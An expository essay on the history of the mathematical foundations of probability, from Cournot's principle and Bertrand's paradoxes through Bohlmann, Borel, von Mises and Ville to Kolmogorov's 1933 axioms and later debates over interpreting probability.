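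We have to pick the event in advance, because every particular sequence of 100 tosses is extremely improbable and one of them always occurs. Even then, in a lottery that draws five numbers out of 90, someone could pick each of the 43,949,268 possible combinations in advance, apply the principle to each and conclude that no combination will win. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, reports that many mathematicians and philosophers now find this objection decisive, and that Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". Shafer's answer is to use the principle only for a limited number of simple predictions. That seems reasonable, but it makes the principle a rule of good practice, which can't be derived from mathematics alone.

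### Frequency and ignorance

The British writers Robert Leslie Ellis, in 1849, and John Venn, in 1888, defined probability directly as frequency. If the probability of a six is the proportion of sixes in a long series of throws, Bernoulli's theorem and Cournot's principle are no longer needed to connect the calculus to the world. The definition also works for a loaded die. If the die shows a six half the time, the probability of a six is 1/2.

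The drawbacks are that a single throw has no probability of its own and that "a long series" needs a definition. Two series of a thousand throws will usually contain different proportions of sixes, so an exact definition seems to need an infinite series, which nobody ever observes. Venn's successors in British statistics did not worry much about this and worked directly with frequencies. Karl Pearson recommended hardly any theoretical reading on probability to his students.

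The English logician George Boole attacked a different part of Laplace's theory in 1854. Laplace gave possibilities equal probabilities when he had no reason to favour any of them, and Boole showed that this can be done in more than one way. For a bag with an enormous number of balls, each black or white, Laplace assumed that every proportion of white balls was equally likely. We could instead assume that every way of colouring the individual balls is equally likely. Each ball is then white with probability 1/2, whatever colour the others are. After ten white draws, the probability that the next ball is white is 11/12 on Laplace's assumption. On the other it is still 1/2, so we could never learn about the remaining balls from the ones we had drawn.

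Boole found the same weakness in an argument by Augustus De Morgan about the solar system. The planets' orbits lie nearly in one plane. De Morgan calculated that if every tilt were equally likely, the probability of so close an agreement would be p = 0.00000012, and he concluded that the odds in favour of some underlying cause were 1 to p. Boole replied that two more numbers matter: the probability a, before we look at the orbits, that every tilt is equally likely, and the probability c of seeing such an agreement if that hypothesis is false. After we have seen the orbits, the probability of the hypothesis is

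ap / (ap + c(1 − a)).

De Morgan's answer follows if a is 1/2 and c is 1. But if a stayed at 1/2 and c were as small as p, the result would be 1/2, and the orbits would be no evidence. Boole doubted that the theory of probability could tell anyone which values to choose.

### Bertrand's paradoxes

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a textbook with several puzzles about equally likely cases. In one, three identical boxes have two drawers each. One box holds two gold medals, one holds two silver medals and one holds one of each. Somebody picks a box at random, so the probability that it is the mixed box is 1/3. They open a drawer and find gold. That rules out the silver box, and since two boxes remain, the probability of the mixed box seems to have risen to 1/2. The same reasoning applies if they find silver, so opening a drawer seems to raise the probability whatever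 is inside.

In Bertrand's box paradox, each of three boxes has two drawers with a coin in each. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and the mixed box has one of each. Someone picks a box at random, opens one of its drawers at random and finds gold. This rules out the silver box and leaves two, which seems to raise the probability of having picked the mixed box from 1/3 to 1/2. Bertrand did not believe this, and Poincaré explained the error by counting drawers instead of boxes. Three of the six drawers contain gold, and only one of those is in the mixed box, so the probability is still 1/3. The two remaining boxes were equally likely at the start but are not once someone has found gold.

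Bertrand's paradox of the great circle concerns areas and lengths. Since the early nineteenth century, mathematicians had extended the classical definition to continuous problems by measuring areas or volumes instead of counting cases. Bertrand asked for the probability that two random points on a sphere are less than ten minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) apart.

If we fix the first point, the share of the sphere's surface within ten minutes of arc of it is about 2.1 in a million, which Bertrand misprinted as twice that. But the two points also lie on a great circle, a circle around the sphere like the equator. Bertrand argued that, by symmetry, it shouldn't matter which great circle through the first point it is, so we can treat it as known. It contains 2,160 arcs of ten minutes each, and the second point is close enough if it falls in one of the two arcs next to the first point. That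 gives a probability of 2/2,160, or 9.3 in ten thousand, more than 400 times the first answer. Bertrand considered both answers equally valid and concluded that the question was not precise enough.

Borel showed in 1909 that the first answer is right. The second wrongly assumes that equal arcs of the great circle are equally likely to contain the second point. The circle has no width, so the probability that the second point falls exactly on a given circle is zero, and we cannot divide zero among the arcs. We have to consider a thin bundle of great circles through the first point instead. If the first point is the North Pole, these are lines of longitude, which meet at the pole and are furthest apart at the equator. The strip they cover is only about 1/690 as wide five minutes from the pole as it is at the equator, so the second point is much less likely to be near the pole than near the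 equator. The share of the strip's area that lies within ten minutes of the pole is again 2.1 in a million, however thin the strip is.

Bertrand's complaint is fairer for his third puzzle, about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, and 1/2 if we choose its direction and its distance from the centre at random. Both calculations are correct, because they describe different ways of choosing a chord.

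The classical rules give consistent answers to anyone who states the equally likely cases in enough detail and takes care with events of zero probability, so the paradoxes did not reveal a contradiction in them. But Poincaré and Borel needed skill to do this, and other people could not learn how from the classical definition. The chord paradox also shows that words like "at random" may not determine the cases, and sometimes only an experiment can. Leibniz was wrong to count a five and a six on two dice as a single case, but physicists later found that this way of counting works for photons. If two photons can each be in either of two equally available states, the three combinations (both in the first, both in the second, one in each) are equally likely.

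## What was tried between 1900 and 1933?

In August 1900 David Hilbert, a mathematician at Göttingen, gave a lecture in Paris on open problems for the new century. The sixth asked for axioms for the parts of physics in which mathematics already played an important role. He ranked probability and mechanics first among these. He wanted axioms like the ones he had recently given geometry, which only described how objects relate to each other, whereas mathematicians had traditionally taken axioms to be evident truths. He said the theorems of geometry should still hold if points, lines and planes were replaced with tables, chairs and beer mugs, as long as these satisfied the axioms. Axioms of this kind for probability would not have to explain what probability is.

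Hilbert cited Georg Bohlmann, a colleague who taught the mathematics of life insurance. Krengel (2025), in *Hilbert's 6th Problem and Bohlmann's "Grundbegriffe"*, argues that Bohlmann suggested the probability part of Hilbert's sixth problem. Hilbert had asked colleagues for problems and had shown no earlier interest in axioms for probability. The lectures he cited were about teaching insurance mathematics in schools, and they were connected with his problem only by a footnote that referred to a forthcoming article containing Bohlmann's axioms. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes it likely that Bohlmann suggested the topic.

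### Bohlmann, Laemmel and Broggi

Bohlmann's main axioms were the addition and multiplication rules, which de Moivre had proved by counting equally likely cases. Shafer and Vovk describe Bohlmann's contribution as calling these rules axioms instead of theorems. Even that was useful, because axioms can cover a loaded die, while de Moivre's proofs apply only when the cases are equally likely.

Krengel (2011) points out in *On the Contributions of Georg Bohlmann to Probability Theory* that Bohlmann also did more than relabel the rules. He treated probability as a function that gives each event a number, and he defined independence. Earlier authors had called two events independent if one does not affect the probability of the other, but they had not explained what "affect" meant. Bohlmann called two events independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities.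 In a 32-card piquet pack, the probability of drawing an ace is 1/8, the probability of a heart is 1/4 and the probability of the ace of hearts is 1/32, so "ace" and "heart" are independent. With a joker added, the product is 4/33 × 8/33, or 32/1089, but the probability of the ace of hearts is 1/33, or 33/1089, so the two events are no longer independent, which few people would guess from the informal wording.

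This first version had several defects. Bohlmann did not say what an event is. He required probabilities to be fractions of whole numbers, but the probability that a random point in a square lies inside the largest circle that fits in the square is π/4, which is irrational. His multiplication axiom used the probability of one event given another, which he had not defined, so it was really a definition. When Hilbert presented the axioms in a 1905 lecture course, he remarked that it was not yet clear which statements were axioms and which were definitions.

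Bohlmann corrected most of this at a congress in Rome in 1908. He dropped the requirement that probabilities be fractions and defined the probability of E given F as the probability of both divided by the probability of F. He defined "equally possible" events as events with equal probabilities. He also showed that three events can be independent in pairs without being independent together. In his example, an urn contains 16 capsules, each with three numbered balls that may be black or white. Each ball is white in 8 capsules and each pair of balls is white in 4, as independence requires. But all three are white in 3 capsules, when independence would require 2.

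Bohlmann acknowledged that he still could not say what an event is. According to Krengel, Kolmogorov could have used Bohlmann's axioms for the finite part of his theory just by adding that events are subsets of a finite set. Kolmogorov seems not to have known about them. Students in Göttingen joked that the only thing anyone knew about a probability was that it lay between 0 and 1.

In his 1904 Zürich dissertation, Rudolf Laemmel also treated the addition and multiplication rules as axioms. He stated the multiplication rule only for independent events and never explained independence, so his axioms did not determine whether the rule applied to the pack with the joker.

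In 1907, Ugo Broggi wrote a dissertation under Hilbert on the axioms of probability. He had two axioms: a certain event has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. He then returned to tradition and defined probability as a ratio, either of numbers of cases or of the sizes of two sets. He also claimed that his addition axiom implied countable additivity, which is the same rule for an infinite list of incompatible events.

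This is false, as Hugo Steinhaus pointed out in 1923. Suppose we pick a whole number (1, 2, 3 and so on) without favouring any. A natural approach is to measure a set by the share of the first n numbers that belong to it, and then let n grow. The even numbers get 1/2. A single number such as 7 gets 0, because its share is only 1/n, but all the whole numbers together get 1.

Suppose we assign probabilities only to finite sets of whole numbers, which get 0, and to sets that leave out finitely many whole numbers, which get 1. Two sets of the second kind always overlap, so if two sets don't overlap, at least one is finite. Their probabilities then add correctly, as 0 + 0 = 0 or 0 + 1 = 1. The set of all whole numbers gets 1, so both of Broggi's axioms hold. But countable additivity fails, because each single number has probability 0, and 0 + 0 + 0 + … is 0, while the whole set has probability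 1.

Countable additivity is therefore an extra assumption, which excludes some otherwise consistent ways of assigning probabilities.

### Measure theory and Borel's strong law

The assumption came from the theory of measure, which generalizes length, area and volume. Émile Borel began it in the 1890s while studying infinite series. He needed to show that a set of points could be negligible even though every stretch of a curve contained some of them. The fractions between 0 and 1 are a simpler example. We can put them in a list, cover the first with an interval of length 1/20, the second with one of length 1/40, the third with one of length 1/80, and so on. The total length is 1/10, and we can make it as small as we like by starting with a shorter interval, so the fractions together have length zero. Earlier theories used only finitely many intervals, which must have a total length of at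 least 1 to cover all these fractions.

In 1901 Henri Lebesgue based a new theory of integration on Borel's idea. Johann Radon extended it in 1913 from ordinary volume to any countably additive way of spreading weight over space. In 1915 Maurice Fréchet observed that much of Radon's reasoning does not use the geometry of space, so it works for a set of any objects, including functions. This mattered for probability because an event is usually not a region of space.

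At first the abstract theory had few interesting examples, as the American mathematician Theophil Hildebrandt complained in 1917. Norbert Wiener supplied one in the early 1920s, using Percy Daniell's related theory of integration. He studied the erratic motion of a particle in a fluid and proved that its path is continuous with probability 1 but has a definite velocity at every moment with probability 0. He needed no general axioms of probability for this.

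In 1930 Otton Nikodym extended a theorem of Radon's to Fréchet's setting. If two measures are defined on the same set, and the second gives size zero to every subset that has size zero under the first, we can calculate the second from the first using a density, just as we calculate the mass of a metal bar from its length and its density at each point. Kolmogorov later used this theorem to define conditional probability in general.

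Borel brought infinite sequences of trials into probability theory in 1909. His strong law of large numbers concerns a single endless sequence of fair coin tosses, whereas Bernoulli's theorem concerns a fixed number of trials. With probability 1, the share of heads converges to one half, which means that for any margin, the share eventually stays within that margin of one half.

We can turn this into a statement about length by writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails and reading the tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The sequences that begin heads, tails, heads correspond to the numbers from 5/8 to 6/8. That interval has length 1/8, which is also the probability of those three tosses. The strong law then means that the numbers in which the proportion of ones doesn't approach 1/2 have total length zero.

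Borel knew he could treat the result as one about length, but he chose another proof. *A History of the Axiomatic Formulation of Probability from Borel to Kolmogorov* (Barone and Novikoff, 1978) examines that proof closely. Borel started with independent trials in which the nth has probability pₙ of success. He found that, with probability 1, there are finitely many successes if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite and infinitely many if it is infinite. For example, the successes eventually stop if the probabilities are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, but continue forever if they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

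To apply this to a coin, Borel checked the number of heads after 2, 4, 6 and more tosses, and counted a check as a "success" if the number was too far from half the tosses. He argued that the probabilities of these successes have a finite sum, so from some point on the share of heads stays close to one half. But the checks are not independent, since each includes all the tosses in the previous check.

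Francesco Cantelli's 1917 work repairs Borel's proof. The probability of any success after the Nth trial is at most the sum of the success probabilities pₙ for n > N. If the sum over all trials is finite, this remainder shrinks to zero as N grows. The argument doesn't require independence, but it does require countable additivity, which Borel was trying to avoid. Mark Kac later remarked that the theorems in Borel's paper were all true but nearly all the proofs were false.

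Borel had two reasons for his distrust. First, he saw no logical absurdity in infinitely many zero probabilities adding up to something positive, as they do when we pick a whole number without favouring any. When one of his calculations produced an infinite sum of zeros, he warned that one could not conclude without special care that the total was zero. Second, he doubted that length could represent a random choice. Most numbers between 0 and 1 have no definition anybody could write down, so he did not see how anyone could choose one. The first worry is reasonable, because countable additivity is an assumption. But avoiding that assumption made his proof worse, and Felix Hausdorff gave a valid one in 1914 by treating the law as a theorem about length.

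Fréchet said in 1937 that all the elements of the modern axioms had come together in 1909, when Borel introduced countable additivity into probability. That seems slightly too early, since Fréchet himself didn't extend measure and integration from geometric spaces to abstract sets until 1915.

### Von Mises and the random sequence

Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician, proposed a very different foundation in 1919. He wanted probability theory to study random sequences, as geometry studies points and lines. In *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, Bienvenu and Shen (2009) draw a clear line between approaches that try to define an individual random object and those that leave that idea in a grey zone between the mathematics and its applications.

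Von Mises called his sequences collectives. For a coin, a collective is an infinite sequence of 1s (heads) and 0s (tails) that satisfies two axioms:

1. The share of 1s among the first n outcomes converges to a limit as n grows. This limit is the probability of heads.
2. The limit stays the same in any infinite subsequence that someone selects by a rule, provided the rule decides whether to include each outcome by looking only at the ones before it.

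The sequence 101010… satisfies the first axiom with limit 1/2 but not the second, because selecting only the odd-numbered outcomes gives all 1s. A gambler who bet on 1 at just those positions would always win. The second axiom therefore expresses the principle that no gambling system works. According to *Randomness*, von Mises compared this with how physicists had made the energy principle part of their theory.

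Probability theory then had to work out the probabilities in new collectives made from old ones. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) gives one of von Mises' examples. He cuts a collective into groups of three and replaces each group with its majority outcome. If the original probability of a 1 is 0.6, the new probability is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.648.

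Von Mises had not defined which selection rules were allowed, and mathematicians soon asked whether collectives existed at all. Suppose a rule can be any function that maps each possible list of past outcomes to "include" or "skip" for the next outcome. For every sequence with infinitely many 1s, one of these functions selects exactly the 1s, which changes the limit to 1. Nobody could find that function without already knowing the sequence, but it exists mathematically. If all functions are allowed, then, the only collectives are trivial ones whose limit is 0 or 1.

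Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each proposed allowing only rules that look for a fixed pattern in the last few outcomes, such as "choose the toss after two tails". An algorithm can easily generate a sequence that satisfies this weaker axiom. Von Mises rejected the proposal for that reason, since he did not think a predictable sequence could be random.

Abraham Wald found a solution that von Mises accepted. He proved in the 1930s that collectives exist for any countable set of rules, meaning any set we can arrange in a list. This is generous enough, because any particular logical system has only countably many formulas with which to state a rule. Wald's method is easiest to see with the single rule "choose the toss after a head". It sorts the tosses into those the rule chooses and those it skips, and makes each group run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The result is

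1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 …

The rule chooses the second, third, sixth and seventh tosses, and so on, which are 1, 0, 1, 0. Half of them are heads, as in the whole sequence. More rules divide the tosses into more groups, and Wald introduced the rules slowly enough to keep the limit at one half.

In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church made the set of rules definite by allowing exactly those that an algorithm can carry out. There are only countably many algorithms, so collectives in his sense exist, but no algorithm can generate one.

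By then Jean Ville, a French student who had heard Wald present his ideas in Vienna, had found a more serious problem. In the sequence above, heads are sometimes ahead of tails and sometimes level, but never behind. With a fair coin, the probability that heads never fall behind is zero. We could exclude this sequence by adding the rule "choose the toss whenever heads and tails are level", which always selects a head. But Ville showed that for any countable set of rules, there is still a collective in which the share of heads approaches one half without ever dropping below it. Collectives can therefore violate laws that hold with probability 1 in ordinary probability theory.

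Ville proposed letting the gambler vary the stakes as well as choose the tosses. Suppose heads never fall behind tails, and their lead grows without limit, but so slowly that the share of heads still converges to one half. A gambler who starts with one coin and stakes one coin on heads every time always has one coin plus the current lead. The gambler never goes bankrupt and can eventually win any amount, even though the share of heads may still converge to one half among the tosses selected by every rule.

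Ville called the gambler's capital a martingale. If m(x) is the capital after a series of outcomes x, fair bets require

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1))/2,

where x0 and x1 are the same series followed by a 0 or a 1. For example, someone with 10 coins who stakes 3 on heads will have 13 or 7, which average 10. Ville proved that for any property with probability zero there is a way of betting, never staking more than one has, that makes the capital grow without limit on every sequence with that property. One martingale can thus exclude any such property, which countably many selection rules cannot always do.

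Fréchet presented Ville's objection at a conference in Geneva in 1937, and Ville published the full argument in 1939. Wald protested that critics who had said collectives excluded too many sequences now said they excluded too few. He also argued that any application needs only finitely many rules. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no need to change his theory, and he admitted that he did not understand Ville's alternative.

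Wald's defence is fair if we only want a practical model of frequencies, but von Mises had claimed to provide a foundation for probability theory. Such a foundation should support the theory's main theorems about infinite sequences, and collectives do not. They were also awkward to use, and Krengel complains about how much effort it takes to describe even one coin toss with them.

The idea became useful again in 1966, when Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who had studied with Kolmogorov, defined a random sequence using the theory of algorithms. A set of sequences has probability zero if, for any positive number ε, we can cover it with simple events whose probabilities add up to at most ε. Martin-Löf called a sequence random if it belongs to none of the sets for which a single algorithm can list such a cover for every ε.

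Some sequences have a 1 in every odd position. The probability of a 1 in each of the first ten odd positions is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001, and an algorithm can bring this below any positive ε by checking more positions. So all of these sequences, including 101010…, are excluded as non-random. The sequences in which heads never fall behind are also excluded. Since there are only countably many algorithms, the excluded sets together still have probability zero, so almost every sequence is random.

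According to *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019), Martin-Löf's random sequences are precisely the collectives that von Mises wanted. But researchers have mostly used them to study randomness itself and made little attempt to rebuild probability theory on them. Martin-Löf's definition also relies on the measure theory that von Mises had hoped to replace.

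### The near misses

Other mathematicians came much closer to the system that prevailed. In 1917 the Russian Sergei Bernstein published axioms that began with comparisons instead of numbers. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and neither can A′ and B′. If A is as likely as A′ and B is as likely as B′, then "A or B" is as likely as "A′ or B′". On a fair die, a 1 is as likely as a 4 and a 2 is as likely as a 5, so "1 or 2" is as likely as "4 or 5". It follows that any two events that each contain m of n equally likely cases are equally likely. Their probability can then depend only on m/n, and Bernstein chose m/n itself as the probability. A second axiom gave him the multiplication rule. He extended the theory to infinitely many propositions, but he published in Russian, and no summary in English appeared until 1974.

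In 1922 the Russian statistician Evgeny Slutsky wanted to remove equally likely cases and the word "probability" from the mathematics. His theory begins by assigning numbers, which he called "valences", to cases. If someone divides a case into smaller ones, their valences must add up to the original valence. With a loaded die, a six might have valence 1/2. If we also toss a coin, we might divide this into 0.3 for "six and heads" and 0.2 for "six and tails". Valences could stand for classical probabilities, frequencies in a finite series or limits of frequencies, and the theorems would be the same. This applied Hilbert's view of axioms to probability, and Kolmogorov later said that Slutsky was the first to give the right picture of the theory's purely mathematical content. But Slutsky treated probability as only one interpretation of his calculus, so he had not given axioms for probability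 itself.

Steinhaus's 1923 article, which corrected Broggi, also gave exact axioms for an infinite series of bets on red or black. They included countable additivity, and required that two finite series of results have equal probabilities if they differ in one place. He borrowed the other axioms from Wacław Sierpiński's description of Lebesgue's theory of length, and showed that the two systems have the same structure. This settled the status of Borel's strong law, which some people had thought had two versions, one about numbers and one about chance. But Steinhaus's axioms covered only one kind of experiment. In 1930 he extended them to repeated random draws from the interval between 0 and 1, but he still depended on geometry.

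The same limitation affected Antoni Łomnicki's 1920 definition of probability, which spread a density over a set in ordinary space, and the abstract theory Cantelli proposed in 1932. Cantelli wanted to avoid mentioning events, chance or independence. He started with a set of points that already had a size, such as a region of a surface, and called two parts "multipliable" if the size of their overlap was the product of their sizes. He could derive Bernoulli's theorem in these terms. But he took the notion of size from geometry, while an axiom system for probability had to state what properties size must have.

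Kolmogorov had already gone further in a short Russian article, dated January 1927 and published in 1929. It described measures on subsets of any set. He did not require every measure to be countably additive, because he wanted the theory to include the share of the whole numbers that belong to a set, which is not countably additive. He did recommend countable additivity for probability, together with the requirement that combinations of events also have probabilities. Otherwise, questions such as how probable it is that an infinite series of random quantities converges might have no definite answer. He also defined independence and the abstract form of Lebesgue's integral, which gives the average value of a random quantity.

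Kolmogorov later thought that this sketch lacked only two parts of the mathematics in his 1933 book: the general treatment of conditional probability, and probabilities for infinitely many quantities at once. Shafer and Vovk add a third omission, that he presented the sketch as a general theory of measure and did not yet call it the theory of probability.

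## What did Kolmogorov's axioms settle, and what did they leave open?

Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), the English translation of his 1933 book, treats probability as a theory that follows from axioms alone, as Hilbert had treated geometry.

### The six axioms on two coin tosses

The theory starts with a set E of possible outcomes and a collection F of subsets of E. The subsets in F are the events that have probabilities. For two tosses of a coin, E contains HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event that the second toss repeats the first is the subset {HH, TT}. Kolmogorov's axioms are:

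1. F is a field, which means that if A and B are in F, so are "A or B" (A ∪ B), "A and B" (A ∩ B) and "A but not B".
2. F contains E itself.
3. Every event A in F has a probability P(A), which is not negative.
4. P(E) = 1.
5. If A and B have no outcome in common, P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).
6. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on is a series of events, each contained in the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) approaches 0 as n grows.

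For the two tosses, we can let F be all 16 subsets of E, which satisfies the first two axioms. If the coin is fair, each outcome has probability 1/4, and the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. These numbers satisfy the next three axioms, and the probability of a repeat is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The sixth axiom holds automatically because, with only four outcomes, a shrinking series of events with no outcome common to all of them must eventually reach the empty set, which has probability 0.

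The axioms also allow HH and TT to have probability 1/2 each, as they would if a machine always repeated its first toss. They don't require the tosses to be independent. Kolmogorov defined independence separately and thought it gave probability theory its special character, since the theory is otherwise only a special case of measure theory. He thought one of the most important problems in the philosophy of science was to work out when we may treat real events as independent, but he left it out of the book.

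The sixth axiom matters only when F is infinite. Given the other five, it is equivalent to countable additivity, so it rules out using a set's share of the whole numbers as its probability. The events "greater than 1", "greater than 2" and so on each have a share of 1, but no number belongs to all of them, so the axiom requires their probabilities to approach 0.

Kolmogorov wrote that real observations involve only finitely many events, that infinite collections are idealized models, and that he was limiting himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy the axiom because this had proved useful. He did not argue that the assignments excluded by the axiom were wrong.

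### New ideas from older mathematics

Kolmogorov's preface listed a few points that would be new to specialists. Two of them became important.

The first was a way to give probabilities to infinitely many quantities at once. We can't list a probability for every endless sequence of coin tosses, but we can give one for every finite sequence, such as 1/8 for heads, tails, heads. These probabilities have to agree with each other. For example, HH and HT must together have the same probability as H on the first toss, and they do, since 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Kolmogorov proved that when the quantities are real numbers, probabilities for finitely many quantities that agree in this way always extend to a single countably additive probability for the whole infinite collection. Events such as "the share of heads converges to one half" then have a definite probability.

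Percy Daniell had proved nearly the same theorem in 1919, without thinking about probability. The Danish mathematician Børge Jessen presented it as a new result in 1929 and learned of Daniell's proof just in time to add a footnote. Shafer and Vovk think Kolmogorov may not have known of Daniell's proof in 1933. But in 1948, after Jessen and Wiener had both drawn attention to Daniell, Kolmogorov and a co-author claimed the construction as a Soviet achievement.

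The second idea was a general definition of conditional probability. Bohlmann's formula for the probability of B given A, P(A ∩ B)/P(A), is undefined when A has probability zero. But people often want to condition on such events, for example when they learn the exact value of a continuous quantity.

Suppose someone picks a number u at random between 0 and 1 and then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability u. Any exact value of u has probability zero. Kolmogorov's solution was to define the conditional probability of heads for all values of u together, as a function of u. The function must have the right averages: over any range of u with positive probability, its average must equal the ordinary conditional probability of heads given that u is in the range. The obvious candidate is u itself. For u up to 1/2, its average is 1/4. The probability that u is in this range and the coin lands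 heads is

∫₀^½ u du = 1/8,

and dividing by 1/2 also gives 1/4.

Nikodym's 1930 theorem on densities guarantees that such a function exists. It is unique except on a set of probability zero. We could change its value at u = 0.3 without affecting any average, so the definition doesn't fix the conditional probability at any single value of u.

Kolmogorov was the first to use Nikodym's mathematics for this purpose, and it changed which probabilities the theory starts from. Earlier mathematicians had usually determined the probability of B after A has happened from the situation itself, then multiplied it by the probability of A to get the probability of both. In Kolmogorov's system, we start with the probability of both and calculate the conditional probability from it.

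### A synthesis in 62 pages

At the 1937 Geneva conference, Fréchet said that having all the ideas in mind was not enough, and that somebody had to bring them together and "take responsibility for saying that nothing further is needed". He credited Kolmogorov with doing this, and did not think Kolmogorov wanted credit for anything else in the axiomatic theory. Kolmogorov wrote to him in 1939 that this account agreed fully with the preface to his own book.

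Shafer and Vovk accept this account and call the 62-page book "a synthesis and a manual", but they find its real originality in its rhetoric and philosophy. In 1933 Kolmogorov called the numbers in his abstract theory probabilities. Slutsky had not done this, and nor had Kolmogorov in his earlier sketch. He could do it partly because his theorems about long series of random quantities had given him the authority to say that the axioms were sufficient.

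If this is right, the date of the axioms depended partly on when a respected mathematician chose to write a short book. The axioms also took longer to gain acceptance than the usual story suggests. In Geneva, the young mathematician Willy Feller called them the starting point for most modern theoretical research, but the statistician Jerzy Neyman presented an updated classical theory without mentioning Kolmogorov. Even enthusiasts did not mention the new definition of conditional probability. Mark Kac, then a student in Lwów, looked at the book and was "frightened away by its abstractness".

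Harald Cramér adopted the axioms in a 1937 textbook, but they became dominant in research and advanced teaching only after the Second World War. In 1953 the American mathematician Joseph Doob published what became the standard treatment of random processes within the axioms. If the milestone is the axioms' general use rather than their publication, it came about 300 years after the Pascal–Fermat letters instead of 279.

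### What was missing in 1933

The axioms left a gap for processes that run in continuous time, such as the motion of a particle in a fluid. Kolmogorov's theorem builds a probability from statements about finitely many moments, and these cannot determine whether a path is continuous. For example, one particle might always stay at position 0, while another stays at 0 except at a single random moment, when it is at position 1. At any moment we name in advance, the second particle is at 0 with probability 1. The two therefore have the same probabilities at every finite set of moments, but only the first has a continuous path. In Kolmogorov's construction, "the path is continuous" is not an event in F, so it has no probability. Wiener had already given it one in his special case, but general methods took decades to develop.

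Another gap concerned Markov processes, in which the future depends on the past only through the present state. To describe such a process, we need the probability of every future event given each present state. Kolmogorov's definition of conditional probability handles one event at a time, and for each event it allows exceptions on a set of states with probability zero. Since there can be uncountably many events, these sets may no longer have probability zero when combined, and the numbers for a given state may not form a probability distribution. Jean Dieudonné published an example of this failure in 1948.

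Conditioning on an event of probability zero also caused trouble, as Kolmogorov showed with Bertrand's great circle. Suppose a random point on a sphere lies on a particular circle through the poles. If we treat this circle as one of all the circles of longitude, the point has probability 1/2 of being within 30 degrees of the equator, because half the sphere's surface is in that band. If we treat the same circle as one of a stack of parallel slices through the sphere, the point is equally likely to be anywhere on it, and the probability is 120/360, or 1/3. Kolmogorov concluded that we cannot condition on an event of probability zero in isolation and must say which family of possible results it belongs to.

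That is clearer than Borel's explanation, but Borel had also required the family to come from a measurement somebody could make, at least approximately. An example Lévy gave in 1959 shows why this matters. Two numbers between 0 and 1 belong to the same group if they differ by a rational number. Somebody picks a number at random and tells us only its group. Each group is countable, so the number cannot be uniformly distributed over it. Under Kolmogorov's definition, the number is still uniformly distributed over the whole interval, which gives probability zero to the group we know it is in. No measurement could identify the group, so the sensible response is to reject the question of how the number is distributed given its group.

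Doob's 1953 book closed most of these gaps. He showed how to construct suitable sets of paths and events for processes in continuous time, and gave conditions under which conditional probabilities form proper distributions. He also added a formal record of what an observer knows at each moment, which let him restate Ville's martingale in Kolmogorov's terms. Other mathematicians, including Kolmogorov, found conditions that exclude examples like Dieudonné's and Lévy's. None of these repairs required changing the six axioms.

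### What do the probabilities refer to?

Kolmogorov himself thought of probabilities as frequencies and used frequencies to motivate the axioms. If an event happens m times in n trials, m/n is never negative, equals 1 for an event that always happens, and adds up for events that exclude each other. He then connected the theory to the world with two principles. The first is that in many repetitions m/n is practically certain to be close to the event's probability, and the second is Cournot's principle. Both principles apply only when the conditions can be repeated without limit, and he later wrote that not every uncertain event has a probability.

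Few people took up this philosophy. It fits badly with Doob's random paths, since many processes run only once. Shafer and Vovk add that it would have been dangerous for Kolmogorov to write about it at length in the Soviet Union. Doob rejected philosophical explanations altogether and left the meaning of probability to the people who use it.

The rival interpretations of probability all have serious problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a probability is an actual frequency, then every coin tossed an odd number of times is biased. A person's probability of living to 80 also depends on whether we compare them with other men, other non-smokers or other philosophy professors. Defining probability as the limiting frequency in an infinite series avoids the first problem, but limiting frequencies do not always satisfy countable additivity. In the sequence 1, 2, 3,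 ..., for example, each whole number has a limiting frequency of 0, but the set of all whole numbers has a limiting frequency of 1.

Karl Popper proposed in 1957 that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of an experimental set-up. He wanted to make sense of statements about single events, such as that a radium atom has probability 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. But the axioms also allow us to calculate the probability of a cause given its effect, and an effect apparently has no tendency to produce its cause. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have an illness, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of the ill and 5 per cent of the healthy. The probability that a patient who tests positive is ill is then 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent, which does not measure a tendency of the test result to produce the illness.

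The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised this objection in 1985. His *Probability, interpretations of* (1998) argues more generally that each interpretation has its own subject matter, which should determine its calculus. If so, we should not expect agreement on a single interpretation, even eventually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is less radical, and predicts that physical, evidential and subjective probability will remain separate notions with many connections between them.

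### Why should degrees of belief obey the axioms?

On the subjective interpretation, a probability is a person's degree of belief. It isn't obvious why degrees of belief should obey Kolmogorov's axioms, and the best-known argument that they should comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. They measured a degree of belief by the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet. Someone who believes to degree 0.3 that a horse will win would pay £30 for a bet that pays £100 if it wins, and would sell the same bet for £30.

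Suppose Ann has degree of belief 0.3 that horse A will win, 0.4 that horse B will win, and only 0.6 that one or the other will win, although additivity requires 0.7. A bookmaker sells her a £100 bet on A for £30 and a £100 bet on B for £40, and buys from her a £100 bet on "A or B" for £60. Ann has paid £70 and received £60. If either horse wins, she collects £100 on one bet and pays out £100 on another. If neither wins, no bet pays out, so she loses £10 whatever happens. If her degree of belief in "A or B" were 0.8, the bookmaker could reverse all three trades and she would again lose £10.

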